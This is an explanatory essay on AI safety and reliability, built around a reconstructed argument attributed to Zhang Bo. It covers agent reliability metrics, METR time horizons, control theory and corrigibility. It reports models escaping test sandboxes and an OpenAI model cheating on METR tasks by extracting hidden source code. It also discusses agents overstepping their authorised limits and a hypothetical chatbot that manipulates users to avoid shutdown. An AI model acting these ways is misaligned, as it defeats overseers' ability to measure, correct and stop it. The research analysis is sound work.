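# Safe, Controllable, Trustworthy and Reliable AI, and Why Safety Problems May Last Until the Theory Matures

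## The claim and where it comes from

Engineers, regulators and the public want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be safe, controllable, trustworthy and reliable. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. It is a property of a whole system in its setting, not of software alone. Controllability is the degree to which authorised people can direct, correct and stop a system soon enough to affect the outcome. Trustworthiness is the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require under stated conditions for a stated time or number of tasks.

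Present systems sometimes fail on each of these counts, and their developers repair the failures that come to light. One argument holds that this will go on for a long time, with safety problems recurring until there is a theory that lets people predict how an AI system will behave in conditions where nobody has tested it. People associate this argument, called the persistence argument here, with Zhang Bo (张钹), a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who helped to found the study of AI in China. Understanding why someone would believe it requires knowing how today's AI systems come to behave as they do.

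### Behaviour that nobody writes down

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. An early, simple example is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt built in 1958. It multiplies each input x_j by a weight w_j, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold b and 0 otherwise. A modern network has many layers of units whose outputs change more gradually, and it can have hundreds of billions of weights.

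Training sets the weights. A developer collects examples, each an input x paired with the answer y that the network ought to give, and starts from more or less random weights. The network computes an answer. A loss function l turns the gap between that answer and y into a number. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how a small change in each weight would raise or lower that number, and a second algorithm, gradient descent, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"), put the aim of the whole procedure into one line:

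$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f_\theta\in F}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\,[\,l(f_\theta(x),\,y)\,]$$

Here f* is the function with the smallest average loss over the data D, out of the family F of all functions that the network could represent. The developer chooses D, F and l, and the computation produces f*. The computation uses only inputs from D, so it doesn't test whether f* gives good answers on other inputs.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are trained by the same procedure, with text as the data. The input is a passage and the answer is the word that comes next, so nobody has to label the text. In a talk that Xu (2023) reported in *大模型与生成式人工智能将带来三大变革* ("Large models and generative AI will bring three great changes"), Zhang named next-word prediction as one of three techniques that made ChatGPT possible. The other two were representing words as lists of numbers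 that carry some of their meaning, and the transformer, a network layout with an "attention" mechanism that weighs the words of a text against one another. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. Nobody writes down at any stage what the model should reply when a user asks for a legal opinion or song lyrics.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools through other software. The model receives a goal and proposes an action, such as a database query. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. This repeats until the task ends. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) lists apps, databases and toolchains among the resources that agents use, and warns that an agent may overstep its authorised boundaries and act without human approval. It adds that people would then struggle to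 assign liability, since the cause might be the model's training, a tool, the agent's memory or an ambiguous instruction.

Developers build systems this way because those who tried to state the behaviour they wanted found that experts cannot list every fact and rule a real task requires. Ji Rongrong, a computer scientist at Xiamen University, gives a small example in a set of lecture slides, Ji (2026), *人工智能前沿进展与大模型时代的人才培养* ("Frontier progress in AI and the training of talent in the era of large models"). A hand-written medical knowledge base can answer that artemisinin inhibits the malaria parasite and that malaria is a disease, but not what the malaria parasite is, because nobody entered that fact. Such a gap is at least easy to see, whereas a trained network is a function that returns some output for every input it can accept, including inputs that resemble nothing in its training data.

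### Three generations of AI

Zhang and colleagues divide the history of AI into generations by the source of the machine's competence. In the first generation, it came from knowledge that people could put into words. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its builders drew rules from 700,000 games by masters, adjusted some 6,000 parameters of its scoring function with masters' help, and had it search 200 million moves a second. People can read and follow such systems, but they work poorly when information is missing or the setting has no fixed structure, as is the case for most human decisions.

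The second generation of AI learns from data. A version of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, played hundreds of millions of games against itself, whereas people have played perhaps 30 million usable games in the history of Go. In 2015, a Microsoft image-recognition network got 3.57 per cent of a standard set of pictures wrong, compared with 5.1 per cent for people. Both systems learned without an expert explaining anything to them, so their results came with no explanation that an expert could check.

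Zhang, Zhu and Su propose a third generation of AI that would combine the knowledge of the first with the data of the second. They say the field needs new explainable and robust theory and methods to develop AI technology that is safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible. A system is explainable if people can follow why it gave a particular output. It is robust if its behaviour stays acceptable when inputs or conditions change, including when someone chooses them to cause failure. Technology Times reported that Zhang announced the plan at the opening of a Center for Fundamental Theories within Tsinghua's AI institute.

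Language models don't quite fit the scheme. By 2023 Zhang was saying that both earlier generations could do only single tasks in restricted fields, and that ChatGPT had overcome this limit. But its developers had built it with the second generation's data-driven methods, and they understood it no better than AlphaGo's developers had understood AlphaGo.

### The Chinese words

Zhang makes most of his statements in Chinese, and the translations wander.

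| Chinese | Pinyin | Word for word | Usual English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全 | anquan | safe, secure | safe; secure |
| 可控 | kekong | able to be controlled | controllable |
| 可信 | kexin | able to be believed | trustworthy; credible |
| 可靠 | kekao | able to be relied on | reliable |
| 可扩展 | kekuozhan | able to be extended | extensible; scalable |

*Anquan* is the hardest term to translate because it covers both safety, which is about harm in general, and security, which is about protection against people who mean to do harm. The English version of the 2020 paper, Zhang, Zhu and Su (2023), *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, uses "safe". Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), a different group, use "security" in the English title of *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, a paper on the dangers of human-level AI. The broad Chinese word suits Zhang's argument because he means both accidents, such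 as when a car meets an unfamiliar road, and attacks, such as when someone doctors an image, and he attributes both to the same weakness.

*Kekuozhan* is also ambiguous. Chinese engineers use it both for a system that extends to new tasks and for one that still works when it becomes much larger, so "extensible" and "scalable" are both fair translations. The English abstract uses "extensible", which fits the 2020 paper's praise for how easily knowledge carries over from one field to another. But the persistence argument depends far more on the second sense, specifically on whether safety itself survives as a system grows.

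*Kekong* ("controllable") does not appear in the 2020 list. It had been added by July 2023, when, according to Xu, Zhang called for AI that is safe, trustworthy, controllable and reliable, and extensibility had been dropped. Zhang may have been responding to ChatGPT, or he may equally have been using the language of policy, in which *anquan kekong* ("safe and controllable") is a fixed phrase. Zhang Hongshi (2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up the building of a safe and controllable system of AI development"), quotes President Xi Jinping using it at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, along with a demand that AI always remain under human control. *Kekong* can also have an industrial meaning. Liu and colleagues published in a collection on AI that is "independently controllable" (*zizhu kekong*), which in Chinese policy means technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut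 off, whether or not people can control what it does.

### What Zhang has said

The 2020 paper comes closest to a theoretical diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues show how a change to a photograph, too slight for people to notice, led a network to a confident wrong answer. They ask why deep learning is so fragile and answer that one can look for the cause only in the theory of machine learning itself. Later they discuss defences against adversarial inputs, which are deliberately chosen to make a system fail. They write that most of these defences rest on experience rather than theory, and that new attacks soon break many of them. They conclude that understanding how the models work inside, together with a third-generation theory, will be "an important route" to robustness.

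The phrase "an important route" is modest because it allows for other routes. The abstract of the 2023 English version makes a stronger claim, that "it is necessary to establish a new explainable and robust AI theory" to develop safe, reliable and extensible AI.

In June 2021 Zhang told the newspaper China Daily that existing algorithms are "very fragile" and become hazardous when the real setting differs much from the training one (Cheng 2021, *AI needs to be safe and controllable, experts say*). Engineers call such a difference a distribution shift, meaning that the data in use differ from the data in training or testing. Zhang's example was the self-driving car, whose developers cannot simulate every situation on the road. He thought the danger was greater because the technology was spreading into new uses faster than people had expected.

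A year later, at an internet conference in Wuzhen, he said something more striking. People had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines came near to human intelligence. Instead, in the translation given in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". By loss of control he did not mean rebellion. He was talking about the difficulty of controlling neural networks, whose builders cannot make them do reliably what they want. (He also thinks that intelligence and complete control pull against each other, which is a separate claim.)

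In his remarks of July 2023, he described an annoying experience with ChatGPT. About a year earlier, while it was still at the laboratory stage, he had asked it for the words of Tsinghua's school song, and it made them up. He typed in the correct words and asked again on several later occasions, but it invented the words each time. From this and similar experience he concluded that errors in such systems are inevitable, that changing the wording of a question can change the answer completely, and that the systems do not detect their own mistakes and are hard to correct. Xu also reports his view that AI still has no general theoretical foundation, and that only a thorough understanding of how large models work inside will yield the "golden key" to future development.

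The anecdote is weak evidence about language models in general. A correction typed into one conversation does not normally change a model's weights, so the repeated error shows less resistance to correction than it seems to. The golden key, as Xu reports it, also opens the way to the *development* of AI, so Zhang was promising progress to an industry audience at least as much as he was warning about harm.

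Zhang also has a commercial interest in the subject. He is chief scientist of RealAI, a Tsinghua-backed company that sells technology for protecting AI systems, and the Logogram essay notes that this gives him some incentive to stress safety and security. The interest doesn't affect whether his argument is sound, but it is a reason to want support from people who don't share it.

In these statements, Zhang says that the algorithms are fragile, that the cause lies in the theory of learning, that repairs do not hold, and that a new theory is necessary. He does not say that safety problems will last until the theory matures. That argument is a reconstruction that joins his remarks, and he should not be held responsible for every step in it.

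### The argument, step by step

1. The behaviour of a modern AI system comes from training, not from a design that someone has stated.
2. No theory predicts that behaviour in conditions where nobody has tested the system.
3. Repairs therefore cover only the failures that people already know about.
4. Growth in capability, autonomy and use keeps supplying new conditions.
5. So failures recur.

The first step is hardly in dispute, given how training works. Developers state what they want from a system, sometimes at great length, and train towards it. These wishes shape the training data, but they are not a specification that the finished system must satisfy.

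Many people besides Zhang accept something like the second claim. In September 2024 a group of scientists that included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao (姚期智) and Stuart Russell declared that the science needed to manage advanced AI and keep its use safe does not yet exist. Their statement appears in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Wu Jiangxing, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a security conference the same year that AI models have three "genetic defects", the first being that nobody can explain them, as Zhang Jiaxing reported in *能否用AI防范AI?* ("Can AI guard against AI?"). These expert judgements show that the opinion is common. Existing theory can predict some things, though, and how much it can predict is a technical question that these judgements do not settle.

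Step three should say that people can *count on* a repair only for the failures they have checked. When developers train away a failure, the repair may well reach beyond the cases they trained on, because networks generalise, but without a theory developers don't know how far it reaches. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, makes a related complaint in Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt*. Safety researchers mostly wait for a finished system, look for its weaknesses and then fix them, and he calls this increasingly inadequate because new risks may emerge as models become more capable, even after the old weaknesses are gone. Dong is not a fully independent source, because he helped to devise the attack method behind the altered photograph in Zhang's paper, and he too works for a company in the safety business.

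The fourth step has gained the most support since Zhang first spoke. In 2021 the new conditions were mainly new places to use an image classifier, but agents add another kind. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports a 2026 statement by Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at China's internet regulator, that when AI moves from answering questions to performing tasks, the risk moves from harmful content to autonomous action. She mentioned recent safety tests in which advanced models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and reached real outside systems. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the Chinese standards body TC260 as asking whether the speed and direction of the technology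 "may exceed human anticipation and control". If AI systems help build their successors, how fast new conditions appear will no longer depend only on how fast people find new uses.

Even if the first four steps are true, the fifth does not quite follow. Suppose that a year's use brings n new kinds of situation and that the system fails in a fraction p of them. The number of new kinds of failure is then n × p. According to step four, n stays large, but none of the steps covers how p changes. To take invented figures, 1,000 new kinds of situation and a failure rate of 5 per cent give 50 new kinds of failure. If the next year brings 10,000 new kinds of situation and a better-trained successor fails in 0.5 per cent of them, there are 50 again. If it fails in 0.05 per cent, there are 5. The argument therefore needs the further premise that p does not fall much faster than n grows. Whether that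 is true is an empirical question, and trained systems could turn out better than Zhang fears, with or without a theory. The severity of the failures also matters, since fifty misquoted songs do much less harm than fifty car crashes.

### Three strengths of conclusion

People who repeat the argument draw conclusions of quite different strength from it, often without noticing.

The weakest version of the claim is that *no guarantee is available*. A guarantee is a proof that a property holds in every case covered by stated assumptions. If no theory connects a system's training to its behaviour in untested conditions, nobody can give such a proof for its behaviour as a whole. This version needs only the first two steps of the argument, and it could be true even if the system never fails again.

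A stronger conclusion is that *failures will keep appearing*. This forecast also depends on the remaining steps and the premise about failure rates. Evidence against it would be a period of years in which capability and use grew and no predictive theory arrived, yet new kinds of serious failure stopped appearing. Zhang's remarks of 2021 and 2022 point to the stronger conclusion, as does Wang's statement that the inherent vulnerability of AI technology is difficult to eliminate.

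The strongest claim is that *only theory can end these problems*. Defending it also requires ruling out every other remedy, including heavier testing, tighter limits on use, human supervision and ordinary safety engineering. The word "necessary" in the 2023 abstract suggests this claim, but many people who share Zhang's worries do not make it. Liu and colleagues ask for firmer theoretical foundations as one of several measures, alongside technical standards and limits on the values built into a system. Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, wants high-risk systems to have monitoring, audit trails and a human fallback, without waiting for a theory. Even if only theory can end the problems, it may not do so. Engineers might use a mature theory to predict exactly when a system will fail and still have no way to prevent the failure except by switching the system off.

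Zhang has always treated measures other than theory as having some use. Around the time of the Wuzhen speech, he recommended strict evaluation, supervision throughout research, development and use, and remedial measures prepared in advance for accidents, with law and public opinion to deal with deliberate misuse. These recommendations are compatible with the strongest conclusion if supervision keeps failures tolerable and only theory can end them. The practical question is then how tolerable supervision can make the failures, which the persistence argument does not cover.

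## Safety and reliability

Whether a failure is tolerable depends on how much damage it does and how often it happens. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines the terms safety engineers use for this. *Harm* is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as an agent's permission to delete files. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. A system is safe when its risk is acceptable. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to AI agents.

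This definition of safety allows some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Aviation certifiers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A common way to measure risk is to multiply probability by severity. By this measure, a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing £100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing £1 million are equal, at £1 each. Few businesses would treat them as equal, since they could absorb the small loss every week and might not survive the large one.

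The usual definition of reliability, with its stated conditions and time, works well for a pump but is hard to apply to an AI agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. People may disagree about what counts as a failure, since an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. Nobody can list the demands it will face, because it may meet any web page, tool or instruction. The conditions also change as other people update the software around it. This matters for the persistence argument, whose fourth step is that new conditions keep arriving, because a reliability figure covers only the conditions under which someone measured it.

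### Safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in software-controlled systems, argues that safety and reliability are different properties and that a system can have either without the other. Testing a valve on a bench can show how reliable it is, but not whether the chemical plant is safe, because that depends on what the valve is connected to, what the operators do and what happens when the valve closes.

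One of Leveson's examples is Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs produced a brief, expected signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as touchdown, and it shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both did what their designers had specified. Car makers now have a standard, ISO 21448, for failures that occur even though every component functions as designed.

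Suppose a company tells an agent to delete all customer records more than five years old. The manager who wrote the instruction forgot that some of these records are evidence in a lawsuit. The agent deletes exactly the records described every time it runs, so it is 100 per cent reliable at following its instructions, but it also destroys the evidence. A less reliable agent that missed some of the evidence would have done less damage. The company could prevent the harm without changing the agent by listing protected records, delaying permanent deletion, or having a lawyer review the job first.

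The same company has another agent that drafts replies to complaints, and half the drafts are useless. A clerk reads each one, throws away the bad ones and writes those replies herself, so the failures waste some of her time but harm nobody. Without her, the agent would fail just as often, but its useless drafts would go to customers. Rabanser and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

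The clerk's case also depends on a failed draft being harmless in itself. An agent that watches for gas leaks and misses half of them is not safe, because doing nothing about a leak is dangerous. A system with no safe fallback has to be reliable to be safe, though reliability alone isn't enough.

### How to measure an agent's reliability

Most published scores for agents are averages that measure the share of tasks completed. Two agents with the same average can behave very differently. For example, agent A might always solve the same 60 tasks out of 100 and never solve the other 40, while agent B has a 60 per cent chance of solving any task on each attempt.

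| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| Succeeds at least once in five attempts | 60% | 99% |
| Succeeds on all five attempts | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k do. Outcome consistency is a score that Rabanser and colleagues use. If the agent succeeds on task t in a fraction p_t of its attempts, and there are T tasks, the score is

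$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

It is 1 when every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task has a 50% chance of success. Agent A's owner can learn which 40 tasks not to give it. Agent B's owner can't do that, but can run it several times and pick a good result, if good results are easy to recognise.

Real agents fall between types A and B. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, with 20 attempts at each. It scored each attempt by checking the databases afterwards, so an agent failed if it refunded the right customer but also altered somebody else's order. Claude Opus 5, from the American company Anthropic, succeeded on 66.5 per cent of single attempts and on all 20 attempts for 47.5 per cent of tasks. A type B agent with the same average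 would have succeeded on all 20 attempts for about 0.03 per cent of tasks, so Opus 5 is much closer to type A. Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 89 per cent of the tasks at least once but only 11 per cent every time. Many failed attempts ended normally after valid actions, with nothing to alert the user that the result was wrong.

The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 26.6 per cent of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 23.4 per cent. Opus 5.5 also earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. But Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 is the better choice for someone who can test five attempts and keep the best, though someone who needs the first attempt to be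 right may prefer Astra.

None of these measures accounts for severity. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both complete 80 per cent of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. The researchers therefore record how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe its violations are on average, scoring low severity as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. They multiply the two to measure risk, so an agent that breaks a rule on 2 per cent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, has a risk of 0.01. They leave risk out of their overall reliability score because, if an agent behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1 per cent, an average would hide the catastrophic failures.

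### Why long tasks are harder

An agent that arranges a business trip may take a hundred steps, and one wrong step can ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent has to get all n steps right, then

$$P(\text{success})=p^{\,n}$$

With p = 0.99 and n = 100, the agent completes the whole task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To complete it 99 per cent of the time, the agent needs a success rate per step of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99 per cent, which means cutting its error rate from one in a hundred steps to one in ten thousand. For a task ten times as long, the error rate would have to fall tenfold again.

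Real errors are not independent. At one extreme, an agent might misread one task in a hundred at the outset, get every step of it wrong, and make no other mistakes. Its success rate per step would still be 99 per cent, but it would complete 99 per cent of its tasks instead of the 37 per cent expected with independent errors. Such clustering raises the completion rate but makes another copy of the same model less useful for checking the work. Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of errors will both miss 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but up to 10 per cent if they tend to miss the same errors.

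Self-correction makes a bigger difference. Suppose the agent still errs on 1 per cent of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten errors before they matter. The effective error rate is then 0.1 per cent, and the agent completes about 90 per cent of its hundred-step tasks. If it repairs 99 in 100 errors, it completes 99 per cent. An agent can therefore become reliable over long tasks without becoming more accurate at each step, provided it can undo its mistakes, which is not possible for some actions, such as sending an email.

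The evidence on self-correction is mixed. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, thought that greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes were the main reasons models had become able to complete longer tasks. By contrast, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that in long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after making an error. This is worse than predicted by the formula, which assumes a constant error rate. However, agents that get barely more than half their steps right are a poor guide to those that get 99 per cent right, and early mistakes may do more damage when there are so many.

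### Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the fullest attempt to compare the two over time. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA consists of questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps, and the team used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

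They ran each task five times, with the models' randomness set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Then they reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They used the results to calculate twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability means that users can judge from an agent's stated confidence when to trust it.

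Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they could solve. They handled broken tools well but often failed when an instruction was reworded, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which answers were wrong, and some of the most recent were worse. Safety improved. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

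Part of the lag may come from how the scores work. A model that fails a task every time has perfect outcome consistency on it. If its successor solves that task half the time, the consistency score drops to zero, even though the successor is more useful. This may help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Most models' scores for coping with tool failures and format changes were already close to the maximum, so they had little room to rise. Neither effect explains the poor results on reworded instructions or on spotting wrong answers, where the case for a real lag is strongest. That case still rests on two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks, and on a single software set-up for each.

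Other tests suggest that more accurate models also tend to be more consistent. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that program in a game engine, the success rate was about 31 points lower when agents had to succeed on all five attempts rather than at least one. The models' ranking barely changed, however (the rank correlation between average success and success on all five was 0.90). *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the most accurate agent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, was also the most consistent. The paper's agents succeeded on 93 per cent of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32 per cent, so users who relied on those reports would have rechecked much correct work.

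A harsher test also makes the near-perfect scores for coping with tool failures less reassuring. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares tasks in a clean setting with versions that have several added complications. The five best models fell from 92.9 to 46.3 per cent. Most of the loss was in tasks that a model no longer solved on any of four attempts, so running the agent again would not have recovered it. Good results in a clean test setting are therefore weak evidence of performance in a messier one, as one would expect from the persistence argument.

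### Half the time, or four times in five

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be before an agent becomes too unreliable to complete it. Task length here means the time a skilled person takes, not how long the agent runs. METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and runs each model several times on each task, about eight according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

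METR estimated in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50 per cent horizon of "at least 16 hours". The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys forecasters about AI, reported in June that the model's 80 per cent horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. An employer who wants the model to succeed four times in five, instead of one in two, therefore has to give it tasks about a fifth as long. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a similar gap in 2025, when METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

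Extending the Mythos curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about four minutes. That is a long extrapolation from an uncertain starting point, and checking it would take many more runs than METR makes. But it shows that the headline figure of 16 hours is a poor guide for anyone who needs dependable results.

The gap also bears on how errors compound. If the chance of failure were the same for every minute of human work, the 50 per cent horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80 per cent one. In both cases it is more than five times. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had suggested a constant failure rate in 2025, concluded in 2026 that the rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of success rate against task length cannot support this conclusion. Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Nearly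 all the successes on long tasks come from those that are easy for the machine, so the curve flattens even if the failure rate does not fall during any task.

Repeated runs give evidence about whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate were constant, four runs of a one-hour task would carry the same total risk as one run of a four-hour task, so requiring four successes in a row would cut the time horizon to a quarter. In METR's data, it shrinks by a factor of only 2.3 or 2.4, according to an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites. Under Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, but it could also mean that the time a task takes humans is a loose measure of its difficulty for machines.

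Two independent studies support the second explanation. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that the average success rate of ten models fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 52.1 per cent on very long ones, but length made almost no difference on tasks that involved extracting structured information.

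Newer horizons are harder to interpret. In its June 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so people had to decide what counted as a failure. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff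 found none of them useful.

Work inside companies may be harder still. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's own data, that the 80 per cent horizon of OpenAI's models on real internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He attributes the difference to benchmarks favouring tasks that a computer can mark. However, staff may hand over harder work as models improve, which would make progress look slower than it was.

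Time horizons also count all failures equally. A run that stops with an error message and a run that wipes a customer's database each count as one failed attempt. If people respond to a longer horizon by giving an agent more access and checking it less often, the total risk can go up even if its failures become rarer.

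## Controllability

How much damage an agent does depends partly on whether anyone can stop it in time. People use the word "control" for several abilities, and an agent's owners can have some without the others. In the earlier example, an agent deletes old customer records, some of which turn out to be evidence in a lawsuit. Control could mean any of four things for the agent's manager.

| Sense of control | What the manager wants to know |
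|---|---|
| Steering | Is there an instruction that gets the old records deleted and keeps the evidence? |
| Intervention | Can she see what the agent is deleting, interrupt it and take over? |
| Obedience | Does it stop when she tells it to? |
| Corrigibility | Does it leave her free to notice the problem and correct it? |

Corrigibility means that a system does not resist correction. An agent could stop whenever the manager told it to and still not be corrigible, for instance if it hid the list of deleted files so that she never had a reason to tell it to stop.

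### Steering and intervention

Steering is the sense used in control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. Engineers describe a machine by its state, a list of n numbers such as its position and speed. They call it controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. In the simplest case the state x changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$$

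where u is the input and the matrices A and B describe the machine. The machine is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, A^(n−1)B] has rank n, which means that the inputs can between them push the state in n independent directions. An engineer can check this on paper before anyone builds the machine, provided she knows A and B.

Nobody has the matrices A and B for the behaviour of an AI agent. Its developers know every weight and can compute its output for any input, but they have no equation for the states that matter to them, such as "evidence destroyed". They can find a good instruction by trial, but they can't show in advance that it will keep working. Zhang was complaining about this inability to steer machines when he said at Wuzhen that people had already lost control of rudimentary ones.

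Standards bodies set a more modest requirement. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) treats controllability as the property that lets a controller, either an authorised person or another external agent, intervene in a system's functioning. The controller must be able to observe the system's state well enough to control it, and the system must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller acts through control points, such as a switch or a software function. In a transfer of control, one controller releases the control points and another takes them over, as when a driver takes the wheel of a self-driving car. The transfer takes time, and either side may be uncertain about what is happening. A system is "out of control" if it is in an unsafe state and cannot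 receive or execute feasible instructions, for example because a connection has broken.

ISO/IEC also counts uncertain states as unsafe, and expects designers to identify a system's states during development. That is feasible for a lift. An agent's designers can easily distinguish "running" from "stopped", but "running" covers both deleting the right files and deleting the wrong ones.

According to the specification, controllability can be important for systems whose behaviour nobody can fully explain or verify. This is a reasonable partial answer to the persistence argument, because people may be able to stop a system they cannot predict. However, without a predictive theory, they can rely on this only if stopping the system doesn't depend on how the trained network behaves. Cutting the computer's power meets that condition, but typing "stop" into a conversation does not, because the word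 is another input to the network.

Cheng Xueqi, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and his colleagues use "controllability" to mean managing risk across a whole society in which people and machines depend on each other. It is the goal at the third of three levels in their scheme for the safety of algorithms. The first level concerns the algorithm alone, and the goal is trustworthiness in its internal decisions. The second concerns an algorithm that serves people, and the goal is regulatability, meaning that others can supervise the service.

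Each goal comes with an unsolved scientific question. For trustworthiness, the question is how to find the conditions under which an uncertain algorithm deserves trust. For regulatability, it is how to monitor a model whose inner workings nobody can see, and for controllability, it is how to detect that the combined system is approaching a critical point. A company could therefore have a working off switch for each of its agents and still lack controllability in Cheng's sense, if agents from thousands of firms could together cause a crash that no single firm foresaw. Answering all three questions requires ways to measure or predict, so the scheme supports Zhang's view that important theory is missing, though this doesn't mean people must wait for the theory before they build off switches.

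### When is obedience enough?

An order to stop helps only if someone gives it at the right moment. Carey and Everitt (2023) define this idea formally in *Human Control*. Their example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot can influence whether a user asks it to shut down by shaping the conversation, and it might open a new chat window after she has asked.

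In their model, the agent first makes a decision that may affect the human. She then either requests shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't. The agent makes a second decision, after which it either has shut down (S = 0), along with any agents it has created, or has not. U is the outcome's value to her, with 0 as a neutral level. The agent is *obedient* if

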